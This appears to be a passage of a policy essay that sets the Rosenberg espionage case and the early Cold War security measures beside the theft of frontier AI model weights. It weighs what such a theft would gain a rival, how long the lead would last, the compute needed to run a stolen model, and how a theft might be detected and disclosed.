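The government charged the Rosenbergs and Sobell with conspiracy to commit espionage in wartime, under the Espionage Act of 1917. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants shared a plan to pass defense information to a foreign country and that at least one of the conspirators had acted to further it. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any secret reached Moscow or was valuable. The indictment did not limit the plan to the atomic bomb, because nobody had linked Sobell to atomic spying, but Hoover publicly presented the case as one about the bomb.

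The trial opened in New York on March 6, 1951, before Judge Irving Kaufman. Ruth Greenglass testified that the Rosenbergs had asked her in November 1944 to recruit her husband, David. David said he gave Julius notes and sketches in January 1945 and a fuller description of the bomb that September. Both said Ethel typed the September notes. The chief prosecutor, Irving Saypol, told the jury that she had struck the keys "blow by blow, against her own country".

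Gold confirmed the Albuquerque meeting, but he had never met the Rosenbergs. Max Elitcher, a Navy engineer, was the only witness who named Sobell as a spy. The direct evidence about atomic espionage by the Rosenbergs therefore came from David and Ruth Greenglass, who hoped to keep Ruth out of prison. The appeals court later acknowledged that the convictions could not stand without David's testimony, but held that the jury was entitled to believe him.

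The defense lawyer, Emanuel Bloch, made the evidence look more important than it was. When prosecutors produced a replica of Greenglass's drawing, Bloch asked the judge to seal it in the interest of national security, hoping to show that his clients were patriotic. According to Kobrick, many observers, including the prosecutors and at least some of the jurors, thought the request was a major blunder because it made the government's claim that the drawing contained the secret of the bomb easier to believe.

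At the trial, Kaufman let prosecutors use the defendants' Communist ties as evidence of motive, and the Rosenbergs refused to say whether they were Communists. While the trial was under way, Saypol announced the arrest of another acquaintance of Julius's and told reporters that the man had been expected to support the Greenglasses' story. The appeals court called this "highly reprehensible" but gave no relief, partly because Bloch had not asked for a mistrial. The jury convicted all three defendants on March 29, after deliberating for eight hours.

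### The evidence that the jury did not hear

According to the NSA's *A Highly Controversial Case of Espionage* (2018), Army codebreakers shared their decrypts with the FBI on the condition that agents use them to start investigations but not as evidence in court. Prosecutors had already followed this agreement in 1949, when they tried Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst whom the decrypts had exposed. An FBI agent testified only that a "confidential informant" had raised suspicion about her. Juries convicted her twice, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts.

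The decrypts, which were kept secret during the Rosenberg trial, would have greatly strengthened the case against Julius, because they described a busy agent whose job, friends and wife's first name matched his. They would have weakened the case against Ethel. A cable of November 27, 1944, reported that she knew about her husband's work but that, because of her delicate health, she "does not work".

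On August 22, 1950, eleven days after Ethel Rosenberg's arrest, Gardner summarized this cable in a handwritten memo. He wrote that Ethel was a party member who knew what her husband did, but that because of illness "she did not engage in the work herself". The Associated Press' *Declassified memo from US codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg's Cold War* (September 2024) describes how her sons, Michael and Robert Meeropol, obtained the memo from the NSA. Robert Meeropol argued that Soviet and American intelligence had both concluded she was not a spy.

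That counts one piece of evidence twice, since Gardner was restating a Soviet cable. His reading still matters because "does not work" could mean that she had no job, and Gardner, who knew the cables best, thought "work" meant spying. The sons believe that the memo reached senior FBI officials, which is plausible because Gardner worked closely with an FBI agent, but nobody has shown that the prosecutors read it. They would have had little legal reason to disclose it, since the Supreme Court did not set out a general duty to give defendants favorable evidence until 1963.

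Secrecy also shaped the public argument. People who thought the government had invented the case could point to a weak trial record, and officials who knew the evidence from Venona could not cite it in reply. Soviet intelligence had already known about Venona for years.

### The sentence and the executions

On April 5, 1951, Kaufman sentenced both Rosenbergs to death. In his statement, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Sentencing of Ethel and Julius Rosenberg*, he called their crime "worse than murder" and said that by giving the Soviets the bomb years early they had, in his opinion, already caused "the Communist aggression in Korea", with more than 50,000 casualties.

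He reasoned that the Rosenbergs had given the Soviets the bomb and that the bomb had led to the war. The first claim was badly wrong, since Greenglass had supplied far less than Fuchs or Hall. The second was a guess, though the Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with Kim Il Sung gives it a little support. History News Network's *The Rosenbergs Were Blamed for Starting a War. It Wasn't True* (2016) rejects the accusation outright, which is fair to the Rosenbergs even if the bomb did contribute to the war.

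Kaufman had privately consulted prosecutors, Justice Department officials and other judges, although he said that he had not asked the prosecution for a recommendation. Hoover had advised against executing Ethel. Fuchs, who had given away far more, was serving 14 years in Britain, and Hall was free.

The last appeal was based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which would have barred Kaufman from imposing a death sentence without the jury's recommendation. Greenglass had handed over his drawings before the Act existed, but the government had charged a conspiracy that lasted until 1950. On June 17, 1953, Justice William O. Douglas postponed the executions so that lower courts could consider whether the newer law applied. The full Supreme Court met in special session and overruled him two days later by six votes to three.

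Officials had worried about the effect abroad. The American ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, warned that even French people who thought the couple guilty overwhelmingly considered the death penalty unjustified. President Dwight Eisenhower refused clemency. The couple was executed at Sing Sing prison in New York on the evening of June 19. Kaufman had moved the executions forward by three hours so they would not fall on the Jewish Sabbath.

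### What later evidence settled

On July 11, 1995, the CIA released the first 49 Venona translations, which dealt with atomic espionage. Five more releases brought the total to about 3,000. The translations, Soviet archives, and the statements of the surviving defendants together answer most of the old questions.

| Person | Outcome in court | What is now clear |
|---|---|---|
| Julius Rosenberg | Executed | He ran a spy network from the early 1940s and recruited Greenglass. His atomic material was of minor value |
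| Ethel Rosenberg | Executed | She knew about the spying. The testimony that she typed the notes was almost certainly false |
| Morton Sobell | 30 years, released in 1969 | He admitted in 2008 that he had spied. His secrets were military but not atomic |
| David Greenglass | 15 years, released in 1960 | He spied, and he admitted in 2001 that he had lied about the typing |
| Ruth Greenglass | Never charged | She helped recruit her husband, and the cables gave her a cover name |
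| Harry Gold | 30 years after pleading guilty separately, released in 1966 | The cables confirm that he was a courier |

Greenglass said in 2001 that he could not remember Ethel typing anything and had backed up his wife Ruth's story to protect her. This fits his 1950 grand jury testimony, unsealed in 2015, in which he said, "I never spoke to my sister about this at all." Ruth first mentioned the typing shortly before the trial, when she still feared an indictment.

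The remaining dispute is whether Ethel took part in the conspiracy in some other way. Kobrick cites a Soviet report of September 1944 that she and Julius had recommended Ruth as a recruit. Harvey Klehr, a historian of American Communism, argues from evidence of this kind that she actively helped the network even if she never handled a secret. That could have been enough to convict her of conspiracy. Her sons deny that she helped recruit anyone. The report about Ruth is hard to dismiss, but it is one line in an intelligence officer's message and falls far short of justifying a death sentence.

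### A security campaign that had already begun

Truman created the federal loyalty program by executive order in March 1947, with loyalty boards in every agency. The boards could treat membership in an organization on the attorney general's list of subversive groups as evidence of disloyalty. Benson and Warner explain that he acted partly for political reasons. Republicans had won Congress in 1946 after accusing Democrats of ignoring Communist infiltration, and Truman hoped to head off harsher laws.

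Soviet espionage in the government was a real problem as well as a political issue. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a former courier for Soviet intelligence, named dozens of government employees as sources, and the decrypts later confirmed much of her account. But the FBI could not use wiretap evidence in court and had not caught anyone in the act, so her statements led to no espionage trials. The most prominent suspect, the former State Department official Alger Hiss, went to prison for perjury. The government could also deal with suspects through loyalty boards, which did not need proof of a crime. The boards questioned people about their friends and beliefs, often on the word of informants the accused could not confront.

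Such screening led the Army to dismiss Julius Rosenberg from a civilian engineering job in 1945 for hiding his Communist Party membership, but the Army did not know he was a spy. Elitcher testified that Rosenberg was relieved that the Army cared only about his politics, and within a couple of years Rosenberg was running agents again. Fuchs and Greenglass would not have come before a federal loyalty board, since Fuchs was a British scientist and Greenglass was a wartime soldier.

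On February 9, 1950, a week after Fuchs's arrest, Senator Joseph McCarthy of Wisconsin told a Republican women's club in Wheeling, West Virginia, that he had a list of Communists in the State Department. The local newspaper reported the number as 205, but McCarthy later gave it as 57. The 205 figure seems to have come from a 1946 letter about employees whom screeners had advised against keeping for various reasons, and it was not a count of Communists.

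McCarthy's speech came soon after Fuchs's arrest, but it was mostly about Hiss, whom a jury had convicted in January, and the loss of China. In the version he read into the *Congressional Record*, he told his audience that they were dealing not with spies who stole the blueprints of new weapons but with people who shaped policy, which he considered worse. Fuchs's arrest probably made listeners readier to believe McCarthy, but it was not the source of his accusation, and McCarthy's lists played no part in finding the atomic spies.

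A Senate subcommittee under Millard Tydings called McCarthy's charges a fraud and a hoax in July 1950, the same month the FBI arrested Julius Rosenberg. Newspaper readers could not easily separate the two stories, and Tydings lost his seat that November. Neither McCarthy nor his critics could cite the Venona decrypts, which would have shown that Soviet agents had worked in the wartime government, a fact Truman kept playing down, and that the FBI was already pursuing them without McCarthy's help. Benson and Warner found no definite evidence that anyone had told Truman about Venona.

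McCarthy later made direct use of the Rosenberg case. In 1953 he hired Roy Cohn, who had questioned Greenglass at the trial, as his chief counsel. That autumn they investigated Army laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, on the theory that a Rosenberg spy ring was still at work there. The investigation found no spies, and nearly all of the dozens of employees the Army had suspended eventually got their jobs back.

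### The Internal Security Act

Congress passed the Internal Security Act in September 1950. The Act required Communist organizations to register with the attorney general, kept their members out of defense plants and denied them passports. It also let the president detain people in an emergency if the government thought they would probably commit espionage or sabotage.

Truman vetoed it on September 22. He argued that the registration rules were about as practical as asking thieves to register with the sheriff, and that the bill's requirement to publish a list of defense plants would help the enemy. He also objected that it would put the government in "the thought control business". By the next day Congress had overridden the veto, 286 to 48 in the House and 57 to 10 in the Senate.

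The registration plan predated the spy cases. The House passed a similar bill in 1948, but the Senate never did. The Soviet test, the arrests, the Korean War and an approaching election all came before the 1950 vote. No one can measure their separate effects, but the war probably influenced more votes than the Rosenberg case did, because American soldiers were fighting a Communist army that September.

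A smaller part of the Act did respond to the spy cases. It gave prosecutors ten years to bring charges for espionage that did not carry the death penalty, instead of the three usual for federal crimes. This was a sensible change, because investigators had learned of wartime spying five years after it happened. Truman had asked for a longer limit in August, in a message that proposed tightening the espionage laws without requiring a political party to register.

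The parts aimed at Communists accomplished little. The party never registered, and in 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not force its members to register. No president used the detention power, and Congress repealed it in 1971.

### Clearances and dissent in nuclear work

Nuclear scientists came under political pressure before Fuchs's espionage became public. In 1949 the uproar over the AEC's fellowship for a Communist student led Congress to require FBI investigations of everyone who held an AEC fellowship, even for research that involved no secrets. The National Academy of Sciences directed its research council to stop administering the awards. According to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *The H-Bomb Crisis* (February 14, 1950), the AEC then found universities willing to administer them. The federation's council protested that this set a dangerous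 precedent.

The same newsletter shows that scientists still spoke freely in the days after Fuchs's arrest. On February 4, twelve physicists, including Bethe, called on the United States to pledge never to be the first to use a hydrogen bomb. Einstein warned on television that such weapons might end all life on Earth. Congressman John Rankin of Mississippi replied that Einstein should have been deported years earlier.

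The AEC soon became stricter. In March it objected to an article by Bethe about the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*, and the magazine had to burn 3,000 printed copies of the issue. Bethe maintained that the passages the AEC wanted removed contained nothing secret. The AEC's intervention kept technical facts out of a public debate that had barely begun, and it matched Strauss's hope that the Fuchs case would make physicists careful about what they said.

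*The Nation*, a left-wing weekly, had warned in 1950 that "defense of the secret will be used to justify anything", a passage reprinted in its *President Truman Announces the US Will Seek to Develop a Hydrogen Bomb*. This was an overstatement, since Bethe and many others went on criticizing the weapon without losing their jobs. But scientists who needed a clearance for their work or wanted to travel abroad now had a reason to keep quiet. In 1952 the State Department refused a passport to the chemist Linus Pauling, who had spoken against the hydrogen bomb.

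### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer had belonged to left-wing circles before the war, and his brother, his wife and a former fiancée had all been Communists. The Army knew this when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. In 1947 the AEC reviewed his file and confirmed his clearance.

In November 1953 William Borden, who had left the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had no new evidence of spying. Much of his case rested on Oppenheimer's resistance to the hydrogen bomb, which Borden interpreted as service to Moscow. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, told Oppenheimer he could resign as a consultant or face a hearing, and Oppenheimer chose the hearing.

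The AEC's final charge was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and continued to oppose it after Truman's decision. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to Army security officers in 1943 about an approach from a friend who had suggested passing information to the Soviets. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands that he understood better and therefore trusted more.

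All three members found Oppenheimer loyal, but two voted against restoring his clearance. They said that a scientist was entitled to his opinions, yet they held his conduct on the hydrogen bomb against him. They thought his lack of enthusiasm had discouraged other scientists and slowed the program, and found this disturbing enough to raise doubts about using him again. By that standard, an adviser who gave honest advice could fail a security test for not supporting the policy warmly enough.

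On June 29 the AEC upheld the decision by four votes to one. Its main opinion relied on Oppenheimer's lies and associations, and disclaimed any reliance on his views about the hydrogen bomb. The 1943 lie was serious, but the government had known about it for years and had continued to trust him. Probably no one would have reopened the file if he had backed the weapon. Henry Smyth, who had also opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, cast the dissenting vote. In 2022 the Energy Department, the AEC's successor, voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

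The spy cases did not make any of this inevitable, and no one charged Oppenheimer with helping Fuchs. But after 1950 officials knew that a spy had sat in on the most secret discussions at Los Alamos, so an old lie by Oppenheimer, its former director, looked worse than it had in 1947.

### The break with Britain

Britain had merged its bomb research into the Manhattan Project in 1943, and its scientists worked at Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of this cooperation by forbidding the AEC to share restricted data with any foreign country. An informal arrangement in January 1948 restored exchanges on a few subjects, but not on how to build weapons.

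On September 20, 1949, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, American, British and Canadian officials began talks in Washington on a much closer partnership. The Americans wanted most production to stay in North America, where Soviet forces could not overrun it. In return, Britain might have received some finished bombs and a share in an integrated program. The British wanted to be able to make their own bombs. By January the two sides were closer to agreement, though Congress would still have had to change the law.

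Fuchs's arrest stopped the Anglo-American atomic talks. The Americans had admitted him to the Manhattan Project on British assurances about his reliability, and he had since become one of the leading scientists in Britain's own program. The American officials responsible for the partnership met in April 1950, according to the State Department, but negotiations did not resume. British security looked worse after Bruno Pontecorvo fled that September and the diplomat Donald Maclean fled in May 1951. Maclean had handled the atomic partnership at the British Embassy in Washington.

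The talks might have failed even without Fuchs's arrest. Secretary Johnson and several members of the Joint Committee disliked sharing secrets, and Britain would not have given up its own bomb easily. But the arrest gave opponents an argument that supporters of the agreement could not answer, just when those supporters needed to persuade Congress. This is one of the clearer cases in which a spy's exposure changed policy directly. The two governments did continue to buy uranium together and share evidence from Soviet tests.

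Britain built its bomb alone and tested it off Australia in October 1952. In 1954 Congress loosened the law on sharing nuclear information, letting allies learn the size, weight and effects of American weapons. Full cooperation on weapon design resumed only with a treaty of July 1958, which took effect while Fuchs was still in prison. By then the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested hydrogen bombs.

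## What a thief gains from model weights compared with bomb designs

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of a bomb that it could not build for another four years. A state that copies the weights of a frontier model gets a finished product that it can use as soon as it has enough chips. But the weights do not include instructions for training the next model, and developers replace their best models every few months. Based on figures for 2026, a rival that copied the best released American model would gain roughly four to seven months. It would lose that gain unless it kept stealing newer models or used the stolen one to speed up its own research.

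### A product without the method

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organization RAND, defines five levels of security. The attackers it considers range from opportunistic criminals to "highly resourced nation-state operations", according to a co-author's summary, Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

RAND's successor to its report on weights, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the theft of methods. It explains that a thief with the weights can run and adapt the model at once without doing any research, whereas stolen methods provide no working model but can improve every model the thief trains afterward. For example, a thief could have gained this advantage by stealing reinforcement learning from human feedback before it was published. That technique uses people's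 ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. According to the report, some methods are more valuable than any single model, provided that the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use them.

The Soviet theft was much more like a theft of methods than a theft of weights. The design showed how to build a bomb, and a country that had it could make as many bombs as its plutonium allowed and then improve on them. The nearest nuclear equivalent to a file of weights would be a working bomb that the thief could copy for almost nothing but could not have designed.

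| | Bomb design, 1945 | Model weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief copies | Instructions for making a bomb | The finished model | Instructions for making better models |
| What else it needs | Reactors, plutonium and skilled manufacturing | Chips to run the model, and software | Many more chips, training data and skilled researchers |
| Time before it is useful | Four years in the Soviet case | Probably days or weeks | Probably months |
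| How long it stays useful | Decades | Months in a race between leading developers, longer for some other uses | Until a better method replaces it |
| Need to steal again | Little | Great | Moderate |
| Whether the victim can undo it | No | No | No |

The last two columns overlap somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he describes as hastily written, thinks they reveal little beyond the model's architecture. He makes an exception for models trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could question the model about them. He also suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the methods too.

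Model weights have one advantage for a thief over Fuchs's papers on the Super, which described a bomb that would not have worked. The developer has already tested the model, so the thief does not risk spending years on a design that fails, and can check whether the weights work by running them.

Neither kind of theft is reversible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the American government might respond to AI crises, says that stolen weights "cannot be 'unreleased'" and concludes that nearly all the useful effort has to come before the theft. That is right about the stolen model, but a thief of weights has to steal again to get each new one, so a developer that discovers the first theft and stops the second still protects most of what the thief wanted. The Soviet Union needed the plutonium design only once, so catching Fuchs in 1950 came too late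 to protect it.

Banerjee thinks a thief might get only one chance, because the developers would then tighten their security, though he would not be surprised if there were many. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, supports the possibility of many chances. It puts the security of frontier companies at about RAND's third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees but not the most capable states.

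### Where nuclear comparisons mislead

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several compare AI chips to fissile material because both are scarce physical inputs that governments can count and withhold. According to the review, proponents of this comparison concede that chips are harder for inspectors to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A country that steals weights can use the model without the chips needed to train it, whereas a country with stolen bomb designs in 1945 still needed reactors to make plutonium.

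The other differences she lists matter most when someone proposes to copy a nuclear institution for AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, it is software, it changes faster than treaties do, and private companies develop it. No event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about how dangerous it is. Most of the scholars she reviewed do not call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a particular weapon. She still finds the comparison useful as a source of concepts and warnings, and argues that we can also learn from policies that worked for bombs but would fail for AI.

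Her method probably favored that conclusion. She included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case and engaged with it in enough depth, so people who think the comparison worthless were less likely to appear. She does report a basic objection from Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the writers she covers, that there is only one nuclear history to learn from and the record of it may be biased.

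Few of the works deal with espionage. Toby Ord comes closest, arguing in 2022 that even with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak about as fast as ideas about the bomb did during the war, leaving rivals close behind. His argument fits training methods better than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important methods are simple enough to pass on in a conversation, while weights are a very large file that a developer can keep on a few guarded machines.

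### The compute needed to run a stolen model

The Soviet Union needed about six kilograms of plutonium for its first bomb and could not have built it with half that amount. Each further bomb used up another six kilograms. A thief with stolen model weights can run the model for a few users on a small number of chips, serve more users with more chips, and use the same chips again the next day. A shortage of chips therefore only limits how much the thief can do with the model, unlike the shortage of plutonium, which kept the Soviets from having a bomb at all.

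The smallest useful number is modest. Tunguz, an investor who follows the industry, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). American companies do not publish the size of their best models, so Kimi K3 serves here as a stand-in. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 trillion bytes. An Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, has 141 billion bytes of memory, so about 20 of them can hold it:

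2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20

Running the model for many users at once takes far more computing power. Models produce text in tokens, each a little shorter than a word. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, planned to charge approved customers $125 per million output tokens for Mythos, a model it did not offer to the general public. The table assumes that a chip produces 300 tokens a second when many users share the model, and that an AI agent, a copy of the model working on a task by itself, produces 50.

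| Use | Output, tokens per second | Chips | A year's output at the Mythos price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 agents for a hacking or intelligence unit | 10,000 | About 33 | $39 million |
| 10,000 agents doing research | 500,000 | About 1,700 | $2 billion |
| A service for 100 million people, 10,000 tokens each a day | 11.6 million | About 39,000 | $46 billion |

These figures could be off by a factor of several. They leave out the text the model reads, which for an agent can far exceed what it writes, and the spare chips needed for busy hours. The price also includes Anthropic's profit, so the thief would spend less. But the rows differ from each other by a factor of twenty or more, and that is unlikely to change. A state with any AI industry could run a stolen model for its spies, and probably for its researchers, but would struggle to use it across its economy.

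A thief short of chips also has to choose between running the stolen model and training its own next one, much as the AEC in 1950 had to choose between making tritium and making plutonium in its reactors.

The extent of China's chip shortage is disputed. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the American share of global compute at about 74 percent. Jones (2026), who writes on AI policy, reports that Anthropic puts the American advantage over China at eleven to one, assuming that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces only 2 to 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The two figures are compatible, since if the United States has 74 percent of global compute, an elevenfold advantage would leave China with a little under 7 percent. A reader commenting on an Asia Society page says that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu cannot meet demand for their models,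 which is consistent with these estimates but is weak evidence.

### How long a stolen lead lasts

The value of a theft depends on how far behind the thief was. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, so the gap between open and closed models roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, collects several estimates on its page *Open-weight models*.

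| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| The same, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, a test of visual reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 (Just Security) | About 7 months |

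Fortune (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek's newest model performed about as well as American models released in February and March, which agrees with the lower figures.

Measuring a gap in months can understate it, though. Epoch AI puts the gap since January at four months, or 8 points on its capability index, and compares that to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The index also has wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model Epoch lists for the spring of 2026, scored 151.6, but its plausible range ran from about 148 to 159, which includes the scores of most of the leading American models.

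Suppose that the victim's best model improves at a steady pace, and that the thief's own models trail it by *L* months. The thief copies the victim's newest model and can use it immediately. The copy does not improve, so after *t* months it is *t* months behind. The thief uses either the copy or its own latest model, whichever is better, so its gap is

gap(*t*) = min(*t*, *L*)

After *L* months the thief's own models have caught up with the stolen copy, and the gap returns to its size before the theft. The table gives the gap in months for four cases, with *L* set to seven.

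| Months after the first theft | No theft | One theft | A theft every three months | One theft, then research 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4.7 |

In the last column, the stolen model helps the thief's researchers work 1.5 times as fast, so their own models match it after 7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7 months instead of seven. If their research then returns to its old speed, the gap stays at 4.7 months, a lasting gain of 2.3 months.

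A thief gains much less from a single theft when it starts closer behind the leader. If the thief is *L* months behind, the lead that the theft removes, added up month by month, is *L*²/2. That is 24.5 for a thief seven months behind and 8 for one four months behind. If the thief needs two months to get the model working, the totals drop to 12.5 and 2. A thief close behind the leader therefore has little reason to steal a model that is already on sale, especially if it expects punishment.

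A few months are worth more in AI than they were in bomb-making. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance by about a factor of three each year, while developers have increased the compute they use for training about fivefold. Together these come to about fifteenfold a year, so a seven-month lead equals roughly

15^(7/12) ≈ 5

times as much effective compute. The Soviet Union saved perhaps two years by stealing the design, but bombs were changing much more slowly.

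### Whether a theft could erase a national lead

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that rivals who stole weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage" and worsen the race. But the lead in released models seems to be months, so stealing their weights would probably save a rival months rather than years. This includes a country with no AI industry, because it can download an open model that is only months behind the best. By contrast, nobody published bomb designs in 1945, so a country without spies had to start from the basic physics.

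Open models have also become better substitutes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated model of January 2025. By August 2026, they thought the best open models could do many of the coding and other tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. Distillation may have helped narrow the gap, as American companies alleged in 2026.

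The claim about years makes more sense for a model that its developer has not released. Banerjee imagines one that speeds up its developer's research fivefold, and thinks stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. But the developer would be using the model too. In six months it would make thirty months of progress at the old pace, and a rival without the model would fall from seven months behind to thirty-one. If the rival stole the model and worked three times as fast, because it had fewer chips, it would be nineteen months behind. The theft would save it a year, but it could not pass a developer that was still working faster.

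A thief could overtake a developer that had stopped development. In a scenario from Wasil and colleagues, an American company pauses work on a very capable model for several months because it cannot yet control the model, and a foreign state steals the weights and continues without safeguards. If that state's research ran three times as fast, its own models would overtake the paused one in a little over two months. Wasil and colleagues present this only as a plausible story, and the model in it is far more capable than any Nevo and colleagues were writing about in 2024. But a theft would do the most harm to the victim's position in circumstances like these, when the victim is holding back for the sake of safety.

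The opposing view rests mainly on compute. Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but its *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition between the two countries, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. On that account, a thief with an eleventh of the chips would have an equally capable model but could run only about an eleventh as many copies.

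According to an analysis that Jones cites from Chatham House, a British research institute, this emphasis on hardware is outdated because DeepSeek reached the frontier through more efficient methods. DeepSeek's efficiency gains were real but smaller than they first appeared. The company reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that figure left out earlier research, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Efficient methods also weaken the case for stealing weights, since a country that has such methods can train good models itself.

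The two sides are partly talking about different uses. Compute strongly limits the use of AI throughout an economy or an army, but only weakly limits uses that need few copies of a model. Those uses also don't depend much on keeping up with the leader. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu that was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A stolen model with a new ability of this kind would stay dangerous until defenders had caught up, even if better models existed by then. Similarly, a bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city long after both countries had better ones.

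### Could the victim judge the loss?

Washington knew roughly what Fuchs had handed over, but almost nothing about what the Soviets could do with it. The developer of a stolen model would be much better placed to find out, because it could remove the safeguards from its own copy and test what the thief could now do. In 1950 the closest equivalent was a calculation of whether the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, would sustain a fusion reaction, and nobody finished it until months after Truman had approved the crash program.

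The thief's supply of chips would also limit the damage. In February 1950, General Loper estimated that the Soviet Union might have as many bombs as the United States, without considering where the plutonium had come from. An analyst today who assumed that a rival was running millions of copies of a stolen model could check that number against the rival's chips and electricity. The check would be only as good as the estimate of Chinese chip production, and Anthropic's eleven-to-one figure depends heavily on such an estimate.

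The developer would know much less about the rival. It might not know whether the thief had taken methods along with the weights. The thief could also keep the model for its own researchers, and outsiders would then see only that its next models were better than expected. Banerjee points out that a developer could easily recognize its own model if the thief offered it to the public, but a state that wanted to speed up its research would have no reason to release it.

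The victim would most need to know how far behind the thief had been, because that gap limits what the thief could gain. Published tests give estimates of three to seven months, but they cover only released models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists "How can the US lead in AI capabilities be measured?" as an open question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate how much would be lost if any particular method were stolen. An official briefing a president in the first week could describe the stolen model in detail but would have to guess how much it had helped the thief.

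## How a theft of weights would be revealed and answered

The American public learned in 1949 that the Soviet Union had the bomb, and four months later that a spy had helped. A theft of model weights could become public before the thief had done anything visible with the model, or it could stay secret for good. As of late November 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. The closest American accusations, made between April and September, were about distillation, and the US government did far less in response than Truman did after the Soviet test.

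### Who would find out first

The Soviet Union could not hide its test because the wind carried the debris to American planes. A stolen model gives off nothing comparable. A data center uses about the same electricity whether its operator stole the model or developed it, and copying leaves the original files in place, so the owner won't find anything missing.

| How the theft comes to light | Who learns first | What remains uncertain |
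|---|---|---|
| Unusual traffic on the developer's network | The developer | Who took the files, and whether they got all of them |
| An intercept or informant in the rival state | An intelligence agency | How the thief got in, and whether it still has access |
| A rival model that behaves suspiciously like the original | Anyone who can test it | Whether the rival stole the weights or distilled the model |
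| An insider's confession | The police or the FBI | Who else was involved |

Fuchs's case combined an intercept with a confession. A developer today has a better chance of catching the theft as it happens, because the files are large. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 trillion bytes. Suppose its developer serves 100 million people and sends them 11.6 million tokens a second, or about 46 million bytes of text. A thief who hid the weights in that traffic and added only 1 percent to it would need

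2.8 × 10¹² ÷ (0.01 × 46 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.1 million seconds

or about 70 days. Adding 10 percent would cut this to a week but would be much easier to notice. Patience is therefore expensive for the thief. A state whose own models trail by four months would receive a model more than two months old, with less than two months of advantage left in it. An insider could avoid the problem by copying the files to a portable drive, if the developer let anyone get that close to them.

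If the developer notices the theft, it may do so within days, before the thief has the model running. Otherwise, the first sign might be an unexpectedly good rival model or an unusually skillful cyberattack, and neither would be strong evidence of theft. In the autumn of 2026 an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks using an open-source Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model that anyone could download. An investigator would have to rule out such models before suspecting a stolen one.

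A company that notices an intruder may also keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message forum and took details of employees' discussions, though not the models themselves. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public, which found out fifteen months later. Metz (2024), in the *New York Times* article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, reported that they did not tell the FBI either, believing the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

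### Who could tell the public

Truman could choose when to announce the Soviet test because the government owned the detection system and employed most of the people who knew. Private companies own the weights of American frontier models, so a president might learn of a theft from a company's lawyers, and the company would have legal duties of its own.

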